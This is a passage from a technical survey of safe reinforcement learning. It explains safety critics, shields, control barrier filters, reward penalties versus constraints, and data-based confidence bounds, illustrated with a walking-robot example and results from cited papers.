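where $c$ is 1 if $s$ is a violation and 0 otherwise. If the proposed action scores below the threshold, a recovery policy that has learned only to raise this value acts instead. Discounting again hides distant failures: with $\gamma = 0.8$, an action that leads to a certain crash ten steps later still scores 0.89. Raising $\gamma$ gives earlier warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too high a setting made safe and unsafe states hard to tell apart.

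They compared algorithms by the ratio of completed tasks to violations during training. Across six simulated tasks, their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. The alternatives included multipliers and reward penalties. On a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, the ratio was three times as high, though they ran each algorithm only three times.

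In most of the simulated tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not escape it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that such a critic could be used to request human help where recovery is hard to learn. In the block-lifting tasks, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model did much better than one that did not.

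### Underestimating safety on purpose

A critic that underestimates safety may cost some reward, but one that overestimates it can let the robot crash. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore bias the critic towards caution. It learns from the agent's own episodes and needs only a signal that marks each failure. With failure probabilities converted to safety values, training minimises

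$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q_g(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\left[Q_g(s,a)\right]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q_g(s,a) - \text{target}\right)^2\right]$$

The squared term fits the critic to what the agent observed. The first term lowers the value of actions that the current policy is likely to choose and raises the value of actions already in the data. An action that the policy is likely to choose but has rarely tried therefore gets a lower safety estimate than the data alone would support.

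When acting, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and chooses the one the critic rates safest. The cutoff for an acceptable action becomes stricter as the failure rate in the previous round of training rises, but if no action passes, the agent still takes the safest one it drew. There is no backup policy, so the agent can only be as safe as the best action in the sample. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also use the critic inside the learner, with a multiplier and a limit on the size of each policy update.

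They prove that, with high probability, each new policy $\pi'$ satisfies

$$V_g^{\pi'}(\rho) \ \ge\ b - \zeta + \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_g}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error and $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic understates the safety advantage. The last term is the shortfall that CPO allows, and $\Delta$ offsets part of it. With the figures used earlier for CPO, $\Delta$ would have to be about 1.4 to cancel the shortfall, although safety values here range only from 0 to 1. The guarantee is therefore useful only for much smaller updates or shorter horizons.

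On five simulated tasks, including an arm pushing an upright block and a four-legged robot learning to walk, the method reduced failures during training by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods, while earning similar task reward. Stricter thresholds reduced failures but slowed learning. Even with a tolerated failure probability of zero, the agents failed quite often at first because the critic was still inaccurate. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

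### When the critic is wrong

More training does not necessarily correct a critic's errors. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot that has to handle a bag safely. If the robot's critic learns only from the actions of a safety policy that never grasps the bag, the critic has almost no data on dragging the bag along the table, which is the kind of action it must later judge. *FAITH* (2026), whose filter uses a learned version of the worst-margin value, calls the result a practical estimate and not a formal certificate because of approximation error and the error that discounting introduces.

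One remedy is to test the proposed action in a simulator before carrying it out. Oh and colleagues trained a small simulated car on two tasks, with five runs of each, to compare two filters built from the same kind of learned safety value and fallback policy. One filter relied on the learned value, while the other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy and allowed the action only if the car stopped within a fixed time in that simulation. The simulation-based filter had no violations. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than CPO or an ordinary learner whose episodes ended at the first violation.

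That result depends on an accurate simulator and a state known to be safe. A stationary car is safe in these tasks, but a walking robot cannot safely stop in mid-stride. Where no such state exists, a designer can allow for errors in the learned value. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) does this by adjusting its switching rule based on observed prediction errors.

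### Shields computed from a model

If the designer knows how actions affect safety, the computer can calculate safety values instead of learning them. A filter built in this way from a finite model is usually called a shield. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start with the highest probability of staying safe forever that any policy can achieve from each state:

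$$V_g^{*}(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe} \\ \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_g^{*}(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Value iteration solves this equation by repeated substitution. It starts with 1 for every safe state and 0 for every unsafe one, then recalculates each state's value from the states that can follow it. After $k$ rounds, each value is the best chance of staying safe for the next $k$ steps, which is at least as high as the chance of staying safe forever. Stopping early can therefore overestimate how safe a state is. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a variant that also provides a guaranteed lower bound $u(s)$, and build the shield from that bound.

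The shield does not apply a fixed cutoff to each action. It keeps track of a required safety level $y$, which starts at the safety threshold. At each step the agent chooses its action probabilities $\pi(a)$ and a new required level $y(s')$ for each possible next state, subject to

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,y(s') \ \ge\ y, \qquad 0 \le y(s') \le u(s')$$

The average required level may not fall, and no state may receive a level higher than it can achieve. At the walking robot's fork, the required level is 0.95. The robot can assign 0.90 to the short route and 1 to the detour and choose each with probability one half, because the average is then 0.95. The shield therefore allows the policy that earns 8.

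The shield also handles the walk with ten shortcuts. If the robot takes the first one, it falls with probability 0.05, so the required level after a safe passage is 1, to keep the average at 0.95. The robot has then used all its allowed risk, and the shield blocks the other nine shortcuts.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that obeys these conditions meets the threshold, however little it has learned, so the guarantee holds during training as well as afterwards. If the safety values are exact, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies that meet the threshold. With approximate values, the gap between the two shrinks to zero as the estimates improve, if some policy strictly exceeds the threshold. The guarantee limits the probability of failure in each episode, so a tolerance of 1 per cent allows an average of 100 failures in 10,000 training episodes.

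Experiments tested the shield on grid worlds and a version of Pacman with more than 100,000 states. For Pacman, the safety model left out the coins, which affect the score but not whether the ghost catches the player. The shielded agents stayed within the safety limit throughout training. CPO and a Lagrangian method also learned to stay within it, but neither earned good rewards on every task. The shield slowed learning most in grid worlds with lava, where the direct route was too dangerous and the agent had to find a longer one.

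The main objection is that designers rarely know the transition probabilities and have to estimate them. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) found that shields that treated the estimates as exact often missed the safety threshold when the number of samples was small or moderate. Their method instead computes an interval for each probability and plans for the worst case within it. Shields built this way met the threshold in the experiments, although each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to measure a small failure rate precisely.

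The extra protection requires data. With few samples, the intervals were so wide that the agent earned less reward, and in one version of Pacman no shield could meet the threshold. With up to 20,000 samples for each state and action, the results were close to those with a known model. Collecting so many samples of dangerous actions is practical in a simulator but not on a real robot.

Other methods are designed to avoid a separate data-gathering stage. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the model, the shield and the policy together, but it still requires knowing which transitions are possible. *ProSh* (2025) replaces the model with a learned backup critic, so its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. Its theory covers only deterministic environments.

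### Limiting how fast the margin may shrink

Shields of this kind need a finite model, whereas a robot's position and speed vary continuously. For such systems, engineers often build the filter from a control barrier function $h(q)$, which gives the safety margin of the robot's configuration $q$. The filter limits how fast this margin may shrink:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\,h(q)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second, a robot with a margin of 2 metres may approach the obstacle at up to 2 metres per second. When the margin is 0.5 metres, the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and when it is zero, the robot may not get any closer. For a controller that acts in discrete steps, the condition becomes $h(q_{k+1}) \ge \rho\,h(q_k)$ with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. After $k$ steps the margin is at least $\rho^k$ times its initial value, so it never becomes negative.

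If the policy proposes a velocity $v$ that breaks the limit, the filter replaces it with the nearest velocity that satisfies it:

$$v_{\text{safe}} = v + \frac{-\alpha h - \nabla h^{\top}v}{\lVert\nabla h\rVert^2}\,\nabla h$$

Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead with a margin of 0.5 metres, and the learner commands a forward speed of 2 metres per second and a sideways speed of 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the filter reduces the forward speed to 0.5 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot can still go around the obstacle. A filter that switched entirely to a backup policy would discard the sideways command too.

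*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula because solving an optimisation problem at every step would slow down thousands of parallel simulations. The paper proves that the continuous-time condition nearly carries over to a simulator with discrete steps. The margin may fall slightly below zero, by an amount that shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter.

The barrier function also has to reflect what the robot can physically do. The formula above assumes that the robot can change its velocity instantly. For the braking car in the previous section, the barrier function would have to subtract the braking distance from the distance to the wall. A more complex robot may have no simple formula, in which case engineers can use reachability values. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that grid methods have computed these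 values in practice for at most six state variables.

### Training with the filter in place

Filters have a reputation for holding learners back. A policy that does not account for its filter may keep proposing unsafe actions and trigger repeated overrides, which control engineers call chattering. Oh and colleagues argue that designers can avoid this by treating the filter as part of the environment from the start of training.

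Their proof concerns a perfect filter, which replaces an action only if it could take the agent out of the largest possible safe set. The filter makes every policy safe and does not change policies that were already safe. The highest return achievable with the filter therefore equals the highest return of any policy that never fails. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems will also converge with the filter, as long as the same filter is kept after training.

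In their car experiments, agents trained behind either filter earned at least as much reward as CPO and the ordinary learner. On one task, the simulation-based filter also sped up learning, probably because the agent spent less time on unsafe actions. These results are evidence against the claim that filtering must harm learning. However, the theorem compares the agent only with policies that never fail. For the walking robot, the best such policy is the detour, so the robot still loses the 2 points by avoiding the short route. An imperfect filter can reduce the score further by blocking safe actions.

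The learner also needs a correct record of what happened. When their recovery policy replaces an action, Thananjeyan and colleagues store the result under the action the task policy proposed, so the task policy learns what follows from its own proposals. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely completed the task.

An agent that has always had a filter may never learn to act safely without one. Yang and colleagues tested this on a simulated navigation task, and added a reward term to teach the policy what the filter was correcting:

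$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min\left\{\nabla h^{\top}v + \alpha h,\ 0\right\} + \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v - v_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1$$

The first part penalises a proposed action that violates the barrier condition, and the rest penalises its distance from the corrected action, with $\sigma$ setting the scale. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 random environments in which the agent reached its goal.

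| Training method | Filter on after training | Filter off after training |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The agent trained with only the filter came to depend on it, and without it did worse than an agent that had never had one. Adding the reward term removed most of this dependence, but an agent trained with the reward term alone did almost as well without a filter as one trained with both. The gap between these two widened from 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion. Keeping the filter on was still the best option, and switching it off raised the failure rate of the agent trained with both from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent.

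Yang and colleagues nevertheless switched the filter off on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, where noisy sensors and limited computing power make filtering difficult. They had trained its walking policies in simulation with both the filter and the reward term. The barrier for obstacles was the robot's distance from the nearest one, and the barrier for stairs was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, to keep the robot from catching its toe. The robot steered around obstacles even when its commands would have led to a collision, and it climbed indoor and outdoor stairs without seeing them. On steps 30 centimetres high, a policy trained without the barrier clipped the risers and stumbled, while the one trained with it climbed up and down. These were demonstrations, without a failure rate over repeated trials.

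## The case for a penalty in the reward, and what one reward cannot express

Multipliers, safety critics and filters all add components to ordinary reinforcement learning. The simplest alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent fails. The designer then defines only a reward, rather than a reward and a cost, and any standard algorithm can train the agent. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) argue in *ROSARL* that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward, so designers would do better to improve the reward than to add a cost function.

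In the video-game experiment of Roy and colleagues, none of 343 combinations of penalties met all three requirements, which were minimum fractions of time. The case for a penalty is strongest for a simpler and stricter requirement, that the agent never fail if it can avoid it.

### Why a finite penalty is enough

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) worked out when a penalty produces a policy that is safe and performs the task as well as any safe policy can. They assume deterministic dynamics, a bounded reward, discounting, and episodes that end when the agent fails. Their viability kernel, known as the safe set in reachability methods, is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. Failure is certain from any state outside it, and they assume it happens within $T$ steps whatever the agent does.

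Suppose the task reward lies between 0 and 1 per step and a failure costs $p$. An agent that has left the kernel can collect at most 1 per step until it fails, so its value is at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^{T}p$$

This bound falls without limit as $p$ grows. Inside the kernel, a policy that never fails never incurs the penalty, so its value does not depend on $p$. A large enough penalty therefore makes leaving the kernel worse than staying, even from the least rewarding state inside. Massiani and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is then safe and has the highest task value of any safe policy.

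Raising the penalty above the minimum does not change the optimal policy, because an agent that never fails never incurs the penalty. A designer who is unsure of the minimum can therefore choose a larger penalty. The proof does not require Slater's condition, which a ban on failure cannot satisfy. It relies instead on the limit on the time to failure.

If the worst safe state has a value of zero, their formula for a sufficient penalty becomes

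$$p^{*} = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the required penalty is about 23 if failure comes within 10 steps and about 420,000 if it can take 100. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 100 steps, it is 177. Discounting multiplies a penalty $T$ steps away by $\gamma^T$, so an agent with a lower $\gamma$ needs a much larger penalty when failure is distant.

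*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses the same comparison, but charges a penalty $C$ on every step after a failure. If every unsafe action leads to failure within $H$ steps, it is enough that

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 100$, the penalty must exceed 1.73 per step, or a discounted total of 173, which is close to the 177 above.

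### Why designers rarely know the right size

To calculate $p^*$, a designer has to know how long an agent can last once failure is unavoidable and how low the value of a safe state can be. Both depend on the boundary of the viability kernel, which is usually unknown. The minimum penalty also depends on the task reward, as Massiani and colleagues show with a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. They solved several versions numerically with $\gamma = 0.6$.

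When the satellite received a reward of 1 at its target orbit and nothing elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough. When it received 1 for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because a satellite already certain to fail could still collect reward as it passed that height. Subtracting reward for high speed and thruster use raised the required penalty to 136, because some safe states then had low values. They advise against giving reward in states from which failure is certain and against subtracting it in safe states. They also recommend applying the penalty at the earliest state from which failure is certain, which shortens $T$.

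The theorem also requires an upper limit on the time to failure, which many smooth models of motion lack. A pencil balanced almost upright, for example, can take arbitrarily long to fall. In a neural network, changing the value of a doomed state also changes the values of nearby safe ones, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case. Larger penalties do not harm the exact optimum, but they warn that very large ones can impair exploration and make the numerical problem harder to solve.

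### Penalties when outcomes are random

Nangue Tasse and colleagues allow random outcomes and replace "never fail" with the aim of making failure as unlikely as possible. Their tasks have no discounting and end in either a safe or an unsafe state. They define the diameter $D$ as the longest expected time to the end under any policy that is sure to finish. The controllability $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, they find the state where the chances of ending safely differ most, and $C$ is the smallest such difference over all pairs. A sufficient penalty is then

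$$(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\frac{D}{C}$$

The numerator is an upper bound on the task reward a riskier policy can gain, and $C$ is the least risk it can add. For the walking robot, the short route gains 4 in task reward and raises the probability of a fall by 0.1, so the penalty must exceed $4/0.1 = 40$.

They also state that any smaller penalty leads to an unsafe optimal policy. But in their four-state example, a smaller penalty that left out $D$ still produced safe policies. The formula is better read as giving a sufficient penalty than the exact minimum.

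Computing $C$ and $D$ requires knowledge of every policy, so the practical algorithm uses the gap between the highest and lowest value estimates seen so far. It does not divide this gap by $C$, and leaving out that division is correct only in deterministic problems. With estimates between 0 and 10, the walking robot would start with a penalty of 10, far below 40. The algorithm relies on further failures to lower the value estimates and so raise the penalty.

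In a simulated navigation task where any collision ended the episode, agents trained this way learned to reach the goal while avoiding hazards, whereas CPO and a Lagrangian method often violated the constraint. Nangue Tasse and colleagues set the constrained methods' limit to zero collisions because it was the best setting they found, but Slater's condition fails at that limit. The comparison therefore favours penalties when the designer wants no failures, but does not test a limit that allows some. In a small grid world with lava, larger penalties slowed training.

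### A small allowance for failure

The operator of the walking robot accepts a 5 per cent chance of a fall. A fixed penalty per fall works like a fixed multiplier. If the penalty is below 40, the robot always takes the short route, and if it is above 40, the robot always takes the detour. At exactly 40, every mixture of the two routes scores equally well. No penalty therefore makes the half-and-half policy that the operator wants the only best one.

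The critical penalty is also 40 for every threshold between 0.90 and 1, so the training algorithm would receive the same penalty from an operator who wanted a safety value of 0.92 as from one who wanted 0.98. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

Adding weighted safety signals to the task reward and solving the result as an ordinary problem may not solve the constrained problem, even with the optimal multipliers. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári calls the general mistake of assuming otherwise the scalarization fallacy. An ordinary problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, but that policy is wrong if the constrained problem can be solved only by randomising. The right policy also maximises the weighted reward, but so do infinitely many others. A zero duality gap therefore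 gives the best task value without identifying the policy that achieves it.

He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy has the same expected result against an opponent who chooses each move with equal probability, but only the equal mixture is still a good choice if the opponent can change strategy. Similarly, a policy solves the constrained problem only if readjusting the multiplier could not worsen the policy's result.

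Szepesvári thinks gradient methods can still find the right mixture if the multiplier changes much faster than the policy. In his simulation of a problem with one state and two actions, the policy converged under this condition. When he reversed the speeds, as he says most published algorithms do, it kept swinging between always taking one action and always taking the other. He knew of no complete proof for the version that converged.

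### Monitoring two regions

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two requirements. A robot moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base.

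One solution is to choose between the two available actions with equal probability everywhere. Let $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the long-run shares of time at the base and in the two regions. Half the visits to the base lead to region 1, and half the steps in region 1 end with the robot staying there, so

$$d_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}d_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}d_1$$

This gives $d_1 = d_0$, and likewise $d_2 = d_0$, so each share is a third. No policy can do better, because the requirements already take up two thirds of the time.

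A single reward could replace the requirements, with a value of 1 at the base, $\lambda_1$ in region 1 and $\lambda_2$ in region 2. If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to the base as often as it can, which is half the time. That leaves only half for the two regions together instead of two thirds. If either weight is above 1, the robot moves to a region with the highest weight and stays there. The right policy is optimal only when both weights equal 1, but then every step gives a reward of 1, so every other policy is optimal too.

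A more elaborate reward on the same three states would not help. It would still have a deterministic optimal policy, and a robot following that policy always leaves the base for the same region, so it never monitors both.

### Making the multiplier part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by letting the agent observe the multipliers. The agent trains on many combinations of state and multipliers, and learns a policy $\pi(s,\lambda)$ that maximises the weighted reward for each of them. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a larger state. The trained agent keeps updating the multipliers while it is in use. Every $T_0$ steps, it applies the primal-dual rule, with step size $\eta$, to its average safety signals over those steps. The multipliers thus record past shortfalls. When the robot has spent too little time in region 1, $\lambda_1$ rises until the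 learned policy sends the robot there and keeps it there for a while.

Memory lets the agent approach the best achievable task value by switching between policies that standard algorithms can find, but it does not raise that value.

The guarantee requires that some policy strictly exceeds every threshold, that no signal differs from its threshold by more than $B$, and that each stretch of $T_0$ steps gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's value. Under these conditions, the long-run average of each safety signal meets its threshold with probability 1, and the expected average task reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best. In the monitoring problem $B$ is $2/3$ and the best value is 0.33, so the expected average task reward is at most 0.11 below the best for $\eta = 0.5$ and at most 0.002 below it for $\eta = 0.01$.

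Unlike the guarantee for a primal-dual mixture, this guarantee covers the path that one robot actually follows, but it applies only in the long run. Suppose the walking robot updates its multiplier after each walk with $\eta = 1$, so that a fall adds 0.95 and a safe walk subtracts 0.05. Once the multiplier is near 40, the robot takes the detour up to 19 times after a fall. If the multiplier starts at zero, however, the robot takes the short route about 800 times before its first detour, and falls about 80 times.

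In a test on the three-state problem, the robot switched between policies that always stayed in region 1 and policies that never stayed there. Its share of time in the region was too high in some stretches of ten steps and too low in others, but averaged a third overall. Ordinary primal-dual training also switched between policies, but much more slowly. In one case the policy took about 8,000 rollouts to change after the multiplier passed 1, because the agent had to relearn what to do. A larger test had four regions, with required shares of time of 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements, though this test had no task reward to compete with them.

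### The reward hypothesis

These examples bear on a long-running dispute. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, found exact conditions for it to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

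- **Completeness:** any two distributions are comparable, even if the verdict is that they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, never changes which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
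- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same step before two futures multiplies the difference between them by a discount factor that depends only on that step.

Bowling and colleagues show that a constrained problem can violate independence and continuity, and the walking robot example violates both. With a threshold of 0.95, the operator prefers the detour to the short route, which is infeasible. When each option is mixed equally with the detour, the detour stays the same, but the short route becomes the half-and-half policy, which is feasible and earns 8 instead of the detour's 6. This reverses the preference, so independence fails. The operator ranks the half-and-half policy first, the detour second and the short route last. Continuity fails because no mixture of the first and last is exactly as good as the detour. The half-and-half policy alone is better, and adding any amount of the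 short route makes it infeasible and so worse.

Someone who favours a single reward could take this as an argument against thresholds. Independence is a standard condition of rational choice, and it seems odd to refuse the short route outright but accept it on the toss of a coin. If every fall does the same fixed amount of damage, a fixed penalty per fall represents the harm correctly, and an operator who uses it has no reason to mix the routes. A threshold makes more sense when the limit itself matters, such as when a contract or a regulator sets it. The theorem can't settle which goals a designer ought to have, because it only identifies the goals a reward can represent.

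In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study goals that minimise a convex function of the occupancy measure, which include constrained problems and the goal of visiting all states as evenly as possible. They prove that for some of these goals, no fixed reward has exactly the same optimal policies, but an agent can still solve them with a reward that changes during training. In each round, one algorithm sets a new reward from the agent's past behaviour, and a standard learning algorithm responds to it. After $K$ rounds, the average of the occupancy measures can come within order $1/\sqrt{K}$ of the best. For a constrained problem, the changing part of the reward is the multiplier, so reward is enough only if the designer gives up a fixed penalty.

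### Ranking safety before reward

Another way to avoid choosing a weight is to use a strict lexicographic ordering. The agent first maximizes its safety value, then chooses the policy with the highest task value among the safest policies. The walking robot would always take the detour, as it does under a rule that allows no failure. In a finite problem, a large enough penalty has the same effect on the optimal policy.

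*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) uses a milder version that ignores any safety above the threshold. This version compares policies by $\min\{V_g, b\}$ first and by $V_r$ only if they tie. With a threshold of 0.95, the detour and the half-and-half policy tie on safety, and the half-and-half policy wins on task value. It is also the solution to the constrained problem. If no policy can reach the threshold, the ordering selects the safest one, whereas the constrained problem has no solution.

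When an agent has several requirements, their order of importance matters only if it cannot meet them all. Tercan and Prabhu note that a designer can then solve a series of constrained problems, adding requirements in order of importance until the next one makes the problem infeasible.

Learning such an ordering directly is difficult because the usual recursion for value functions does not hold. One adaptation of Q-learning keeps only actions whose predicted safety value meets the threshold, then chooses the most rewarding of them. The prediction covers only the future, so the agent doesn't take into account whether it has already used up its allowance. The method can also fail when the more important objective is to reach a goal. With discounting, the agent may meet the threshold only on the last step before the goal, and it ignores the second objective everywhere else. Without discounting,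 every action that keeps the goal reachable meets the threshold, so the agent can put off reaching the goal forever.

Tercan and Prabhu instead adjust the policy's parameters to improve the less important objective while limiting harm to the more important one. In a small maze where avoiding penalty squares came first and speed second, seven of ten training runs produced policies that succeeded in 90 per cent of episodes. When reaching the goal came first and avoiding penalty squares second, only four of ten did. These success rates are too low for a safety-critical system, especially on such small problems.

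### Which requirements a penalty can express

A designer can use a penalty to count each failure as a fixed loss of reward, or to require the agent to avoid failure wherever it can. A penalty can also enforce a failure allowance above zero if risk and reward vary smoothly. Suppose the walking robot can choose its speed, and a speed with fall probability $x$ gives a task value of $6 + 4\sqrt{10x}$. A penalty of about 28.3 per fall then makes $x = 0.05$ the single best choice. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept that the optimal multiplier identifies the right policy whenever only one policy maximises the weighted reward. The designer still has to find the right penalty, which depends on the whole trade-off between speed and falls.

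A fixed penalty cannot single out the right policy when the allowance requires a random choice between options, as with the two routes, or when several minimum shares of time compete, as in the monitoring problem.

Even when the goal is only to ban failure, a penalty can make the right policy optimal without ranking all the others correctly. With a penalty of 50 per fall, the detour is worth 6 and the short route 5, so the detour is best. But a clumsy version of the detour, worth only 3, ranks below the short route even though it never falls. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to reproduce the designer's whole ranking of policies. They prove that a single reward can do this for several objectives only if the ranking matches a fixed weighted sum of those objectives. This rules out strict lexicographic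 orderings and thresholds, apart from trivial cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

Some safety requirements concern what an agent could do rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that must always be able to return to its starting state. In a known environment, the designer can list the states from which return is impossible and penalise them. But no single reward works in every environment, because the list depends on how actions change the state. Eysenbach and colleagues address the same requirement with a reset policy, which learns from experience which actions the agent can undo.

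## The case for bounds certified from data

A policy can appear to meet a safety threshold by luck. If a walking robot's true safety value on the short route is 0.90, it has a 35 per cent chance of completing ten trips without falling, which would give a measured value of 1. Supporters of certification argue that a threshold means little until data show, with a stated level of confidence, that the policy meets it.

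The designer accepts a policy only if $L \ge b$, where $b$ is the safety threshold and $L$ is a lower confidence bound on the policy's true safety value that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. A policy with a bound of 0.93 fails a threshold of 0.95 but may still be safe, because a small sample gives a low bound even for a good policy. A conservative safety critic also includes a margin for error, but its designer does not set that margin from a chosen confidence level.

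### Certifying the walking robot

Suppose the operator tests a policy by letting the robot walk $n$ times, and accepts the policy only if the robot never falls. A policy with a safety value of 0.95 passes with probability $0.95^n$. This probability first drops below 5 per cent at $n = 59$, so 59 walks without a fall certify a safety value of at least 0.95 at 95 per cent confidence. The threshold of 0.95 limits how often the robot falls, and the confidence level limits how often the test accepts an unsafe policy. For 99 per cent confidence, the operator needs 90 walks without a fall.

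This calculation works because each walk either succeeds or fails. Hoeffding's inequality covers any return between 0 and 1, and gives the bound

$$L = \text{average return} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With an average of 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the operator needs 600 walks to raise $L$ to 0.95. The inequality requires ten times as much data because it uses only the average and range of the returns, so it must hold even for the most variable returns possible.

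A safe policy may also fail the 59-walk test. The table gives the chance of passing for robots that take the short route on different shares of their walks.

| Share of walks on the short route | Task value | True safety value | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 10% | 6.4 | 0.99 | 55% |
| 20% | 6.8 | 0.98 | 30% |
| 50% | 8.0 | 0.95 | 4.8% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 0.90 | 0.2% |

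The half-and-half policy solves the constrained problem, but it almost always fails the test. More data would not help. A policy with a safety value of 0.9499 is unsafe, so a valid test must reject it at least 95 per cent of the time, and no test can reliably tell it apart from a policy with a value of exactly 0.95.

A designer who wants a certificate therefore has to aim for a safety value above the threshold. A policy with a safety value of 0.96 has a task value of 7.6, and an operator using a test that tolerates some falls would need roughly 3,700 walks to have a 90 per cent chance of certifying it.

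### Reusing old data

Testing a new policy directly exposes the robot to whatever dangers the policy has. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, instead calculate a confidence bound from episodes that an older policy has already produced. They use importance weighting, which counts an old episode more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. With $G_i$ for the return of episode $i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the weighted return is

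$$X_i = G_i \prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Suppose the old policy takes each route half the time and the new one takes the short route on 10 per cent of walks. Each old walk on the short route has weight $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, and each old walk on the detour has weight $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$. The expected weighted return is $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1.8 \times 1 = 0.99$, which is the new policy's true safety value.

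The old data are less informative than direct tests because the weighted returns range up to 1.8. If the sample average is 0.99, certifying a lower bound of 0.95 with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 3,030 old walks, compared with about 940 walks under the new policy.

The range grows quickly with episode length because the ratios multiply. Thomas and colleagues tested this on mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way up a hill. In episodes of 20 steps, the largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest in 100,000 episodes was about 316 and the average was 0.191. At 95 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, which is useless for a value between 0 and 1.

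They solved this by capping every weighted return at a number $c$. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true value. With $\bar{Y}$ for the average of the capped returns and $\hat{\sigma}^2$ for their sample variance, the bound is

$$L = \bar{Y} - \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{\sigma}^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

A low cap discards too much of the return, while a high one makes the last term large. The method chooses the cap $c$ using 5% of the data and calculates the bound from the rest. On mountain car, the best cap was around 100, and the lower bound was 0.154.

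A second test used a simulator built from a large company's website records, in which a policy chose which advertisements to show. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086. After 2 million simulated episodes, the 95 per cent lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just enough to certify an improvement. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect that much data in days or weeks, but few robots could. The threshold in this test was the old policy's task value, but the same calculation applies to a safety signal.

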